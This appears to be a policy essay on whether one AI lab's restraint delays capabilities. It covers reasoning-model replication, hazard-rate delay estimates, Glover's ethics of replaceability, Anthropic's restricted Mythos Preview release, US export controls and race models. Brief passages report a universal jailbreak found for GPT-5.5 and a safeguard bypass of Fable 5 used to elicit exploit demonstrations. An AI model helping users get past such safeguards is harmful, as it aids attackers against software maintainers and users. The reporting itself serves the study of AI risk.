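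Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that reasoning models were unusually easy to match at first. OpenAI had used relatively little compute for this new stage of training, so any company with a strong base model could do the same. He expected matching to get harder as labs used more compute. On this view, the lags in early 2025 were short partly because the method was new, and they don't show how quickly labs can match an advance that needs a huge training run.

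### How the causes probably combined

These explanations are compatible if each accounts for a different part of the timing. Public research and stronger base models had brought several labs close to building reasoning models by mid-2024. OpenAI's launch then gave them a reason to move people and compute to the problem at the same time. How quickly each lab responded depended on its earlier work and on how soon it chose to release a model.

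DeepSeek most likely discovered much of the method independently, helped by the news that it worked. If so, its position was roughly like Galileo's with the telescope, except that DeepSeek had been working on its own version for months before the news arrived. Copying OpenAI's outputs may have helped slightly, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary. Leaked details are also possible, though there is less public evidence for them than for the other explanations.

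DeepSeek could settle whether it discovered long reasoning independently by publishing dated training logs from 2024. R1-Zero's logs wouldn't be enough, because R1-Zero was built on V3, which Amodei says DeepSeek trained in November and December, after o1-preview came out. The logs would have to cover the first smaller experiment in which Wang and Guo saw a model begin to reason at length. If that experiment took place before OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September, the discovery was independent in the strict sense, but if it dates from October, the announcement may have prompted it.

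To settle the dispute over outputs, DeepSeek would have to release the examples it used to train R1 and say which model wrote each one, and OpenAI would have to show the prompts sent from the suspicious accounts and the responses. To test whether AI-written web pages affected R1-Zero, a lab could train a base model only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, apply DeepSeek's method and compare the results. For Google and Anthropic, the most useful record would be the date of each lab's first successful internal reasoning model, which would show how much of its lag came from research and how much from a decision to wait.

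## How much delay one lab's restraint buys

If OpenAI had never built o1, another lab would probably have built a reasoning model eventually. The delay might have been only a few weeks if rivals were already close, or more than a year if they needed OpenAI's success to take the idea seriously. A lab considering unilateral restraint (delaying or forgoing training, release or publication without any promise that others will do the same) needs to know which is closer to the truth.

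### The replaceability argument

The replaceability argument is that holding back achieves little because another lab will soon do the same thing. It has three premises:

1. If one lab holds back, another will soon reach the same capability.
2. The harm will be at least as great when the capability comes from the other lab.
3. Holding back costs the first lab something, such as money, influence or the chance to do safety research.

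If all three are true, restraint does little good and may do harm.

Anthropic has changed its safety policy partly because of this argument. The old policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, with an escape clause in case competitors didn't do the same. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now warns that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

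Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to back an international way to pace AI development. The signatories said competition was too intense for any one lab to slow down by itself.

The first premise depends on what "soon" means. If *T* is the time until the world gets a capability, then

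delay = E[*T* if the lab abstains] − E[*T* if it doesn't]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The world can "get" a capability on several different dates. A model that might escape its developers' control is dangerous as soon as any lab has it, while a model that helps criminals is dangerous once they can use it. The calculations below count the time until the first lab succeeds. They assume that labs release what they build and that rivals carry on as before, and their rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

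### If each lab would find it independently

Suppose five labs are working separately on the same capability, and each has a hazard rate of one per year, so any one of them would take a year on average. Together they have a rate of five per year, and the first success comes after 12/5 = 2.4 months on average. If one lab abstains, the average wait is 12/4 = 3 months. Its restraint delays the first success by 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

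If the labs' rates add up to *H* and the abstaining lab's own rate is *h*, the general formula is

delay = 1/(*H* − *h*) − 1/*H*

The 18-day delay is an average of two outcomes. In four out of five cases, another lab would have been first anyway, so abstaining changes nothing. In the remaining case, the abstaining lab would have been first, and its restraint delays the capability by three months on average.

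If a lab has already succeeded and has good reason to think it was first, withholding its result delays the capability by three months. That is five times the figure for a lab deciding whether to start, so the replaceability argument is much weaker once a lab has a finished model.

The average delay also grows if nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is easy, so each lab averages 1.8 successes per year, or hard, so each averages 0.2. If one lab abstains, the delay is ten days if the problem is easy and three months if it is hard. The average is 1.7 months, nearly three times the original figure, even though each lab's average rate is still one per year.

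These rates apply to a capability that every lab is pursuing. An odd technique that other labs don't think is worth trying may be closer to an ordinary scientific idea, which Clancy estimates has a 2 to 3% chance of being rediscovered each year. At that rate, the average wait would be 33 to 50 years.

### If followers depend on a leader

Now suppose one leader has a rate of one per year, and four followers have a rate of only 0.1 each because they get most of their ideas from the leader. The first success comes after 12/1.4 = 8.6 months on average. Without the leader, it comes after 12/0.4 = 30 months. The leader's restraint delays the first success by about 21 months. If the leader has already succeeded, withholding the result and all news of it gives the full 30 months of delay.

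An outsider could easily mistake this situation for independent discovery. Suppose the leader releases its model, and the release raises each follower's rate of success from 0.1 to one per year. The first follower will match the leader in three months on average. Among five independent labs, the second success also comes an average of three months after the first. An outsider would see the same lag in both industries, but withholding a finished result would delay the capability by three months among the independent labs and by 30 months where followers depend on the leader's release.

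The time between the first lab's release and the next lab's is the minimum delay the first lab could have caused by holding back, as long as its release didn't slow anyone down. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. If DeepSeek would have released its model on the same date without OpenAI's launch, OpenAI could have delayed public access to reasoning models by about 69 days by holding back. If the launch made DeepSeek or others work harder or release earlier, the delay would have been longer.

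### If labs follow the same evidence

If every lab is following the same scaling curve, chance matters less. The capability arrives when the best-equipped lab has enough effective compute. If that lab abstains, the capability is delayed until the next lab has enough. With a twofold compute gap and moderate assumptions about shared progress, the lag formula gives a delay of about three months. If any other lab abstains, there is no delay.

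By this reasoning, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have delayed the frontier much by holding back alone in September 2026, because their best models were almost equally capable. If both had held back, Moonshot would have reached the same level four or five months later, assuming it had learned nothing from them.

A lab can also slow down without stopping. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that spends half its compute on research gets through this period in 18 months, while a lab that spends a quarter takes 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds only about four months because the lab's total compute keeps growing, so steps that start later have more compute available.

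One lab's restraint can't delay a capability by longer than the gap to the next lab. If a lab holds back for four months and its closest rival is three months behind, the fourth month adds no delay, because the rival will already have the capability.

### Which kinds of restraint work

A lab can refuse to train a model, keep it private, release it without explaining how it works, or restrict what departing staff can take with them. The table shows the effect of each choice under each explanation of why labs stay close. With the last two, the public still gets the capability on launch day, so those columns show only how long they delay rivals in building their own version.

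| How rivals get there | Not training | Training but not releasing | Releasing without describing | Limiting what staff carry away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Wait for the next success | Same wait | No delay | No delay |
| Shared evidence | The next lab's lag | Same lag | No delay | No delay |
| Papers and products | Long delay | Long if secret, shorter if announced | Some delay | No delay |
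| People | Long delay | Long only if staff keep quiet | Little delay | Some delay |

Not training the model delays the capability under all four explanations if the lab would have been first to reach it. Under independent discovery or shared evidence, the delay is likely to be weeks or months, as in the calculations above. It is longer if rivals depend on the lab's papers and products, because they will have no result to read about or copy. Staff can still take promising ideas to a rival, but they can't report that the ideas worked at full scale. Not training is also the only option that avoids dangers inside the lab, such as theft of the model.

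If rivals are working independently or following the same trend, training a model without releasing it delays public access by as much as not training it, because their progress doesn't depend on the release. If rivals learn from products, secrecy matters a great deal, because they can't test a private model or train on its answers. If knowledge moves with people, secrecy depends on whether the staff who know about the work leave or talk.

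Releasing a model without describing how it was made doesn't slow rivals that don't need the description. Rivals that learn from papers and products lose the paper but can still study the product. OpenAI kept its training method for o1 secret, for example, but five rivals still followed within six months. Staff who know the method can also explain it in conversation.

Limiting what departing staff take to rivals delays those rivals only if they need that knowledge. It can't stop a rival from distilling a public model, and it makes no difference to a lab that is working out the method for itself. Even where rivals learn mainly by hiring, a six-month non-compete clause might delay them by only two or three months.

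### What secrecy adds

Secrecy helps only where information would otherwise have flowed. Suppose the rivals' combined rate is *R* without the leader's information and *R*′ with it. Keeping the information secret then delays the first rival by

1/*R* − 1/*R*′

Four independent labs have a combined rate of four per year whether or not they hear from the leader, so secrecy adds no delay. The four dependent followers have a combined rate of 0.4 per year if the leader stays secret (*R*) and 4 per year if they hear from it (*R*′), so secrecy adds 30 − 3 = 27 months.

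A lab that announces a result but withholds the model loses part of this delay, because rivals learn from the announcement that the result is possible. If the news alone raises each follower's rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the average wait for the first follower falls from 30 months to 10. The announcement then removes 20 of the 27 months of delay, and withholding the model and its method preserves only the other seven. The loss would be smaller if rivals already expected the result.

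A lab that stays silent about a danger also keeps people from preparing for it. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes openness about what a system can do from openness about its code and science. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public plan, and it doesn't require technical detail. Bostrom also mentions telling only selected audiences. A lab could, for instance, warn the people who need to fix a weakness without telling its competitors, but the more people it tells, the more likely competitors are to find out.

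### Openness and the option of pausing

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it shortens leads. If all developers have the same algorithms or even the same code, they differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. A leader then can't slow down without giving up its lead.

This matters most if some safety work can't begin until a system is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is working. A leader three months ahead would lose its lead halfway through. Openness could also rule out safety measures that make a system less effective, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower.

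More competitors also make it more likely that one of them will be careless. If each has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five competitors and 88% with twenty.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a leader with a 12-month lead that wants to keep risk below a fixed ceiling when it resumes development after a pause. Under the model's assumptions, the leader should either not pause or use its entire lead. But in one scenario, an immediate pause would need at least 17 months of safety research to meet the ceiling, which is five months longer than the lead.

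*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is more encouraging about what a leader can do alone. It models two rival countries and puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% if both paused. The leader can't pause any longer without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause of 24 months would reduce the chance to 7%.

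These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country gets through the transition safely. If the other country then has to get through it too, even the 24-month joint pause leaves the chance at 79%. The exact percentages come from assumed inputs, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies within the model. Both models give the leader a year's head start, several times the gap between the leading AI labs in 2026.

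Gan's conclusion about openness seems to contradict Bostrom's. In Gan's model, labs race because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. If they all published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that suited the whole group.

Complete sharing would also make one lab's restraint cause a longer delay. Suppose three equal labs pool their research and one stops. Gan's formula implies that this delays the transition for everyone by about 2.3 months, from 18 months to 20.3. If the three had worked separately, the other two would still have made the transition after 18 months.

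Bostrom and Gan disagree largely because they make different assumptions about who is racing. Gan models identical labs that would all lose everything in a catastrophe, so each has a reason to slow down once the prize no longer depends on speed. Bostrom worries about a competitor that doesn't take the risk seriously. Gan also acknowledges that real publication is delayed, leaves some work private and reaches foreign rivals, so Bostrom's account is a better guide to the effects of partial openness.

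Bostrom allows an exception for information published early. If the dangerous stage is still far off, most of what labs publish now would have spread by then anyway, so a lab could be open at first and become secretive later. The closer the dangerous capability is, the less this exception covers. Being free to become secretive also weakens one argument for openness, because a lab that can stop sharing at any time hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits. Bostrom does think labs should share safety techniques, as long as doing so doesn't reveal too much else.

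### Whether a small difference matters

A lab isn't necessarily justified in going ahead just because its restraint would make little difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

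Glover separates the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. People often confuse the two when a problem is large. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarizes the point with the example of a donation that saves one person, which won't end a famine but matters a great deal to that person. Similarly, an 18-day delay may be brief in the history of AI but still long enough to repair a hospital's computer systems.

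Harms can also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes just one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so the villagers again lose everything, although no bandit does noticeable harm to any one villager. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch.

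This reasoning applies when harm is a matter of degree, but not in the same way when there is a sharp threshold. In an election, for example, an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. Delay in AI can be of either type. If defenders will finish repairing a set of software weaknesses on a fixed date, and a new model would let attackers do damage every day until then, each day of delay prevents a day of damage. But if a control method takes six months to build and one lab's restraint provides only three, the delay may achieve nothing unless another lab adds to it.

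A delay also does little good if nobody uses it. If the defenders won't start their repairs until the model comes out, holding it back for 18 days only postpones the damage by 18 days.

### When every lab makes the same excuse

The claim that an act makes no difference at all is harder to answer. Kagan (2011) describes why it troubles even people who judge acts only by their results. Some acts have bad results if enough people do them, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one person does.

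Five independent labs come close to this situation. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would add just 18 days of delay. The table shows what happens as they stop one by one.

| Labs still working | Average wait for the first success | Delay added by the last lab to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 months | – |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months |
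| 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0 | No success | No limit |

A lab's restraint delays a capability longer when other labs are also holding back. The excuse that someone else will build it anyway is strongest when every lab relies on it, and it no longer applies to the last lab still working. This gives labs a reason to promise to stop if the others do. Anthropic's policy includes some such commitments, which apply if the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

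Glover rejects a common reply to the excuse, which is to ask what would happen if everyone acted that way. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if every scientist took such a job *when an equally good replacement would otherwise take it*, the result would be much the same as for one scientist. Leaving out what others will do can lead to dangerous advice, such as that a country should disarm alone when its enemies won't.

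Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do more useful research instead, and may change what colleagues consider acceptable. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Some of these effects are self-reinforcing. A vote for a small party that is bound to lose can encourage others to support it next time, and a few people selling a currency can start a run on it.

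Williams and Freund see effects like these in Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. An actual pause would have credibly signalled that the company thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. Many companies modelled their safety policies on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They still think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

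Glover admits that side effects aren't always decisive. A scientist with no influence, little money and a large family might do more good by taking the job. A frontier lab is in a very different position, because there are few such labs and governments, rivals and the press notice what they do.

### Where the weapons job is a poor comparison

Glover's example has only one vacancy, so a reluctant scientist who takes it keeps out someone who might do the work more enthusiastically. But a lab that trains an AI model doesn't stop other labs from training theirs, so the world may end up with both the careful lab's model and the careless lab's.

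Going ahead can even help the careless lab. A release shows that the capability is possible and provides a model to distil, and the staff who built the model may later join the careless lab. This help makes no difference if the careless lab would have succeeded just as soon without it, but in the example with a leader and four followers, it brings the first follower's success forward by 27 months.

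A lab that argues "better us than them" therefore needs a reason why its presence at the frontier makes the other labs safer. Anthropic's reason is that it can do safety research and advance the public benefit. This is a claim about the lab's influence, so it could be true or false however long the lab's restraint would delay new capabilities.

### Whether being replaceable removes responsibility

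Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. On this view, it matters who does the harm as well as how much harm is done.

Glover is sceptical, because other people may suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He considers the philosopher Bernard Williams's case in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses in order to protect his own integrity gives that integrity too much weight. We can admire the person who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong choice.

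Most people seem to treat replaceability as relevant to blame. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when that person would have been harder to replace. This is evidence about how people judge, and they could be wrong. If being replaceable removed all responsibility, five labs that each had a ready replacement could together cause a disaster for which none of them was responsible.

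MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, is more moderate. He argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as "one important moral consideration", and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career. On this view, other considerations can also matter, including promises the lab has made.

Labs also have to estimate how replaceable they are, and they profit from a high estimate. Pomona College's summary of Glover raises the general danger that people would excuse terrible behaviour with bad arguments about making no difference. Labs could also overestimate their replaceability by honest mistake. The structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein overestimated their risk of losing to a rival about threefold. Suppose a lab with a finished model thought its rivals would reach the same capability at a combined rate of four per year, when the true rate was 1.33.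 It would expect withholding the model to delay the capability by three months, when the expected delay was really nine.

The excuse that a rival would soon have released a similar model also covers only the harm that the rival's model would have done. If a lab releases a model with weaker safeguards than its rival would have used, the lab is responsible for the extra harm, however soon the rival would have released its own.

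## What happened when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would give the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in the first published comparison. Some commentators concluded that the restriction had been pointless. Later tests showed that the version Anthropic had given its partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5, and the public waited two to three months for a model at that level.

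### The restriction and OpenAI's release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and wanted these organisations to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

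Although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it published test results, so rivals learned at once what a model could do. Google, which competes with Anthropic, was one of the launch partners and could use the model itself for security work.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April and to software developers the next day. It rated the model's hacking ability "High" but not "Critical", the more serious level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) argues that such abilities will spread widely anyway, so it is better to give them to many defenders and use filters to block misuse. In May OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*.

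### Whether the two models were equal

Britain's AISI tested both models. In some tasks, the model has to break into a single, self-contained system, and in others it has to attack a whole simulated network in many steps. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second involves an industrial control system. Neither network has anyone defending it.

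| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level single tasks | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| Company network, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Industrial system, complete attacks | None | 3 of 10 | None |

AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on single tasks was within the margin of error. Their ranking is also unreliable, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* earlier reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks.

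On 13 May AISI published the better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities since its launch. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that partners had been using this version since 7 April and AISI's first tests used an earlier internal one. The April tie was therefore between GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had already improved on.

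Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. If two equally good models succeeded nine times between them, Mythos would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Epoch AI's evidence is stronger because it combines about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index. Epoch estimates that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. After allowing for the 16 days between the launches, the central estimates put Mythos Preview about three and a half months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5.

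That lead is in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, but curl was already heavily checked and its maintainers had used other AI tools on it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

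### Why the announcement can't explain GPT-5.5

OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-5.5, the main stage of its training, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 March that the company had completed the initial development of a model codenamed Spud, The Information reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* says that pre-training was complete and that Altman expected a very strong model within a few weeks. Axios identifies Spud as GPT-5.5. Olson's Bloomberg column *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (2026), published early on 7 April, already described OpenAI's plans to go public as depending on Spud.

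OpenAI still had 30 days of work to do after 24 March, 16 of them after Anthropic's announcement. In that time it could have added some training on security tasks or brought the release forward. But it also had to run safety tests and collect feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, so it had little time for a major change. OpenAI was already preparing for models with this kind of ability, and had introduced safeguards against hacking with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

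OpenAI could have heard about Mythos Preview before the announcement, because many of Anthropic's partners had been using it for several weeks by then. Even so, the news would probably have come too late to influence a pre-training run that ended on 24 March.

AISI sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and Anthropic says much the same about Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took the GPT-5.5 results as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4% on the expert tasks, 19 percentage points below GPT-5.5, which was released seven weeks later.

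If AISI is right, a lab that makes its model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, intentionally or not. All the leading labs compete on coding, so shared evidence about what to build next could lead them to dangerous hacking abilities at about the same time. But this doesn't explain how Anthropic and OpenAI reached such similar coding ability in the same spring. The dates rule out the April announcement as the cause of this similarity, but not earlier links through staff, products and shared suppliers.

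OpenAI's internal test results from 2025 and early 2026 would help to distinguish between the explanations. If its models' hacking scores rose steadily along with their coding scores, the by-product explanation would be more convincing. If the hacking scores jumped after OpenAI added specific security training, the next question would be where it got the idea for that training.

### What the delay achieved

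The length of the delay depends on which version of Mythos Preview is being matched. GPT-5.5 gave the public something close to the early version after 16 days. The stronger version took longer to match. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic added strong safeguards for public use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to be slightly behind Mythos 5 on security tests, reached the public on 9 July, after 93 days. So if Anthropic had released nothing, its restriction would have delayed public access to this level of ability by about three months.

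Large organisations used the time to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, according to the technology site devtake.

Volunteers and small teams maintain much open-source software, and they struggled to keep up with Anthropic's reports. A news report reposted on longform.social says that Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. By 7 June, two days before Fable 5 came out, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

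Five months after the launch, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and another 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not confirmed as fixed. The ledger can't include everything that partners repaired, because Firefox 150 alone had more than 202 fixes. But the low count suggests that two months was far too short for open-source maintainers. More time would have helped them, but so would more people to write and check patches.

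Anthropic also used the delay to build safeguards, which it had said it needed before releasing a model of this kind. AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of getting past its safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for that model by 30 June. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before the launch. The two tests were run differently, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the results suggest that the extra weeks were useful.

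The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed, pointing out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that anyone could use GPT-5.5, and that an analysis had found a smaller, cheaper model to be just as good when the user gave it more help. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the restriction, or may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Schneier posted on 13 May, the same day AISI published its results for the stronger version, so his comparison was soon out of date for exploiting flaws. He could still be right about finding them, where Epoch AI's evidence is much less clear.

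The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction from the start, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that it sounded necessary to give the software industry time to prepare. Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5's public launch caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence that a model at its level, with its safeguards, was less dangerous than people feared. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was better at building attacks and which Anthropic would have released before its new safeguards were ready.

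### What the US government did in June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that if the government recalled every company's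 models over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would halt.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated online access to a model as an export, although it had said in published opinions that remote use of software generally wasn't one. The department also cited rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify a restriction that covered foreigners everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

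On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique and agreed to give the government more access for testing before future releases. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

OpenAI faced fewer restrictions at first. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* found no clear reason why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic faced export controls, and mentions reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. The scores don't prove that the models were equally dangerous, because Epoch AI considers top CyberGym scores too close to the maximum to distinguish the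 best models. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but the export-control order still covered it.

GPT-5.5 is a better comparison for Fable 5, since both were public. In April, AISI had found a much broader jailbreak for GPT-5.5 than the one Amazon reported for Fable 5, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The government may have worried more about Fable 5 because the model behind its safeguards was stronger, but outsiders can't check this reasoning because the government didn't publish the order.

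The difference narrowed on 26 June, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this voluntary but didn't want it to become the long-term default. The administration approved a general release 13 days later, according to Quartz (2026). Critics told Fortune that the government was creating an informal licensing system without published rules or a right of appeal. For a few days at the end of June, the government was holding back the best models of both leading labs, which neither lab could have done alone.

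## How rivals respond when one lab holds back

The delay calculations so far assumed that rivals carry on as before when one lab holds back. But some may rush to take the lead, while others may slow down because they feel less pressure or because the first lab's caution has alarmed them.

### Why a small lead leaves little room for caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pessimistic case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

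A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts second place only if

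*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

So the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. Teams that know less take fewer risks. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. If teams don't even know their own capability, they choose *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster under these formulas when *e* is 1 and μ is 2.

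| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When teams hardly mind losing (*e* = 0.1), μ is 1, and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win.

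The effect on risk also depends on which team drops out. With five fully informed teams, the average risk stays at 67% if the leader leaves, because the runner-up takes its place and has another team just as close behind. If the runner-up leaves instead, the leader's margin grows and the risk falls to 37.5%.

Frontier labs resemble the model's fully informed teams, since they publish benchmark scores and test each other's products. But the model has one race with one winner, while AI companies have swapped places many times and kept selling their products. A lab that expects another chance has less reason to take risks to win now. The model fits better if labs believe that the first to automate AI research will win for good.

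### The unilateralist's curse

Labs can also disagree honestly about whether a release is dangerous. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem this creates in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should.

Suppose releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates the value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. A single lab would wrongly release the model 16% of the time. If five labs judge separately, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%, and with twenty labs it is 97%. If one of the five promises never to release it, the chance falls only to 50%.

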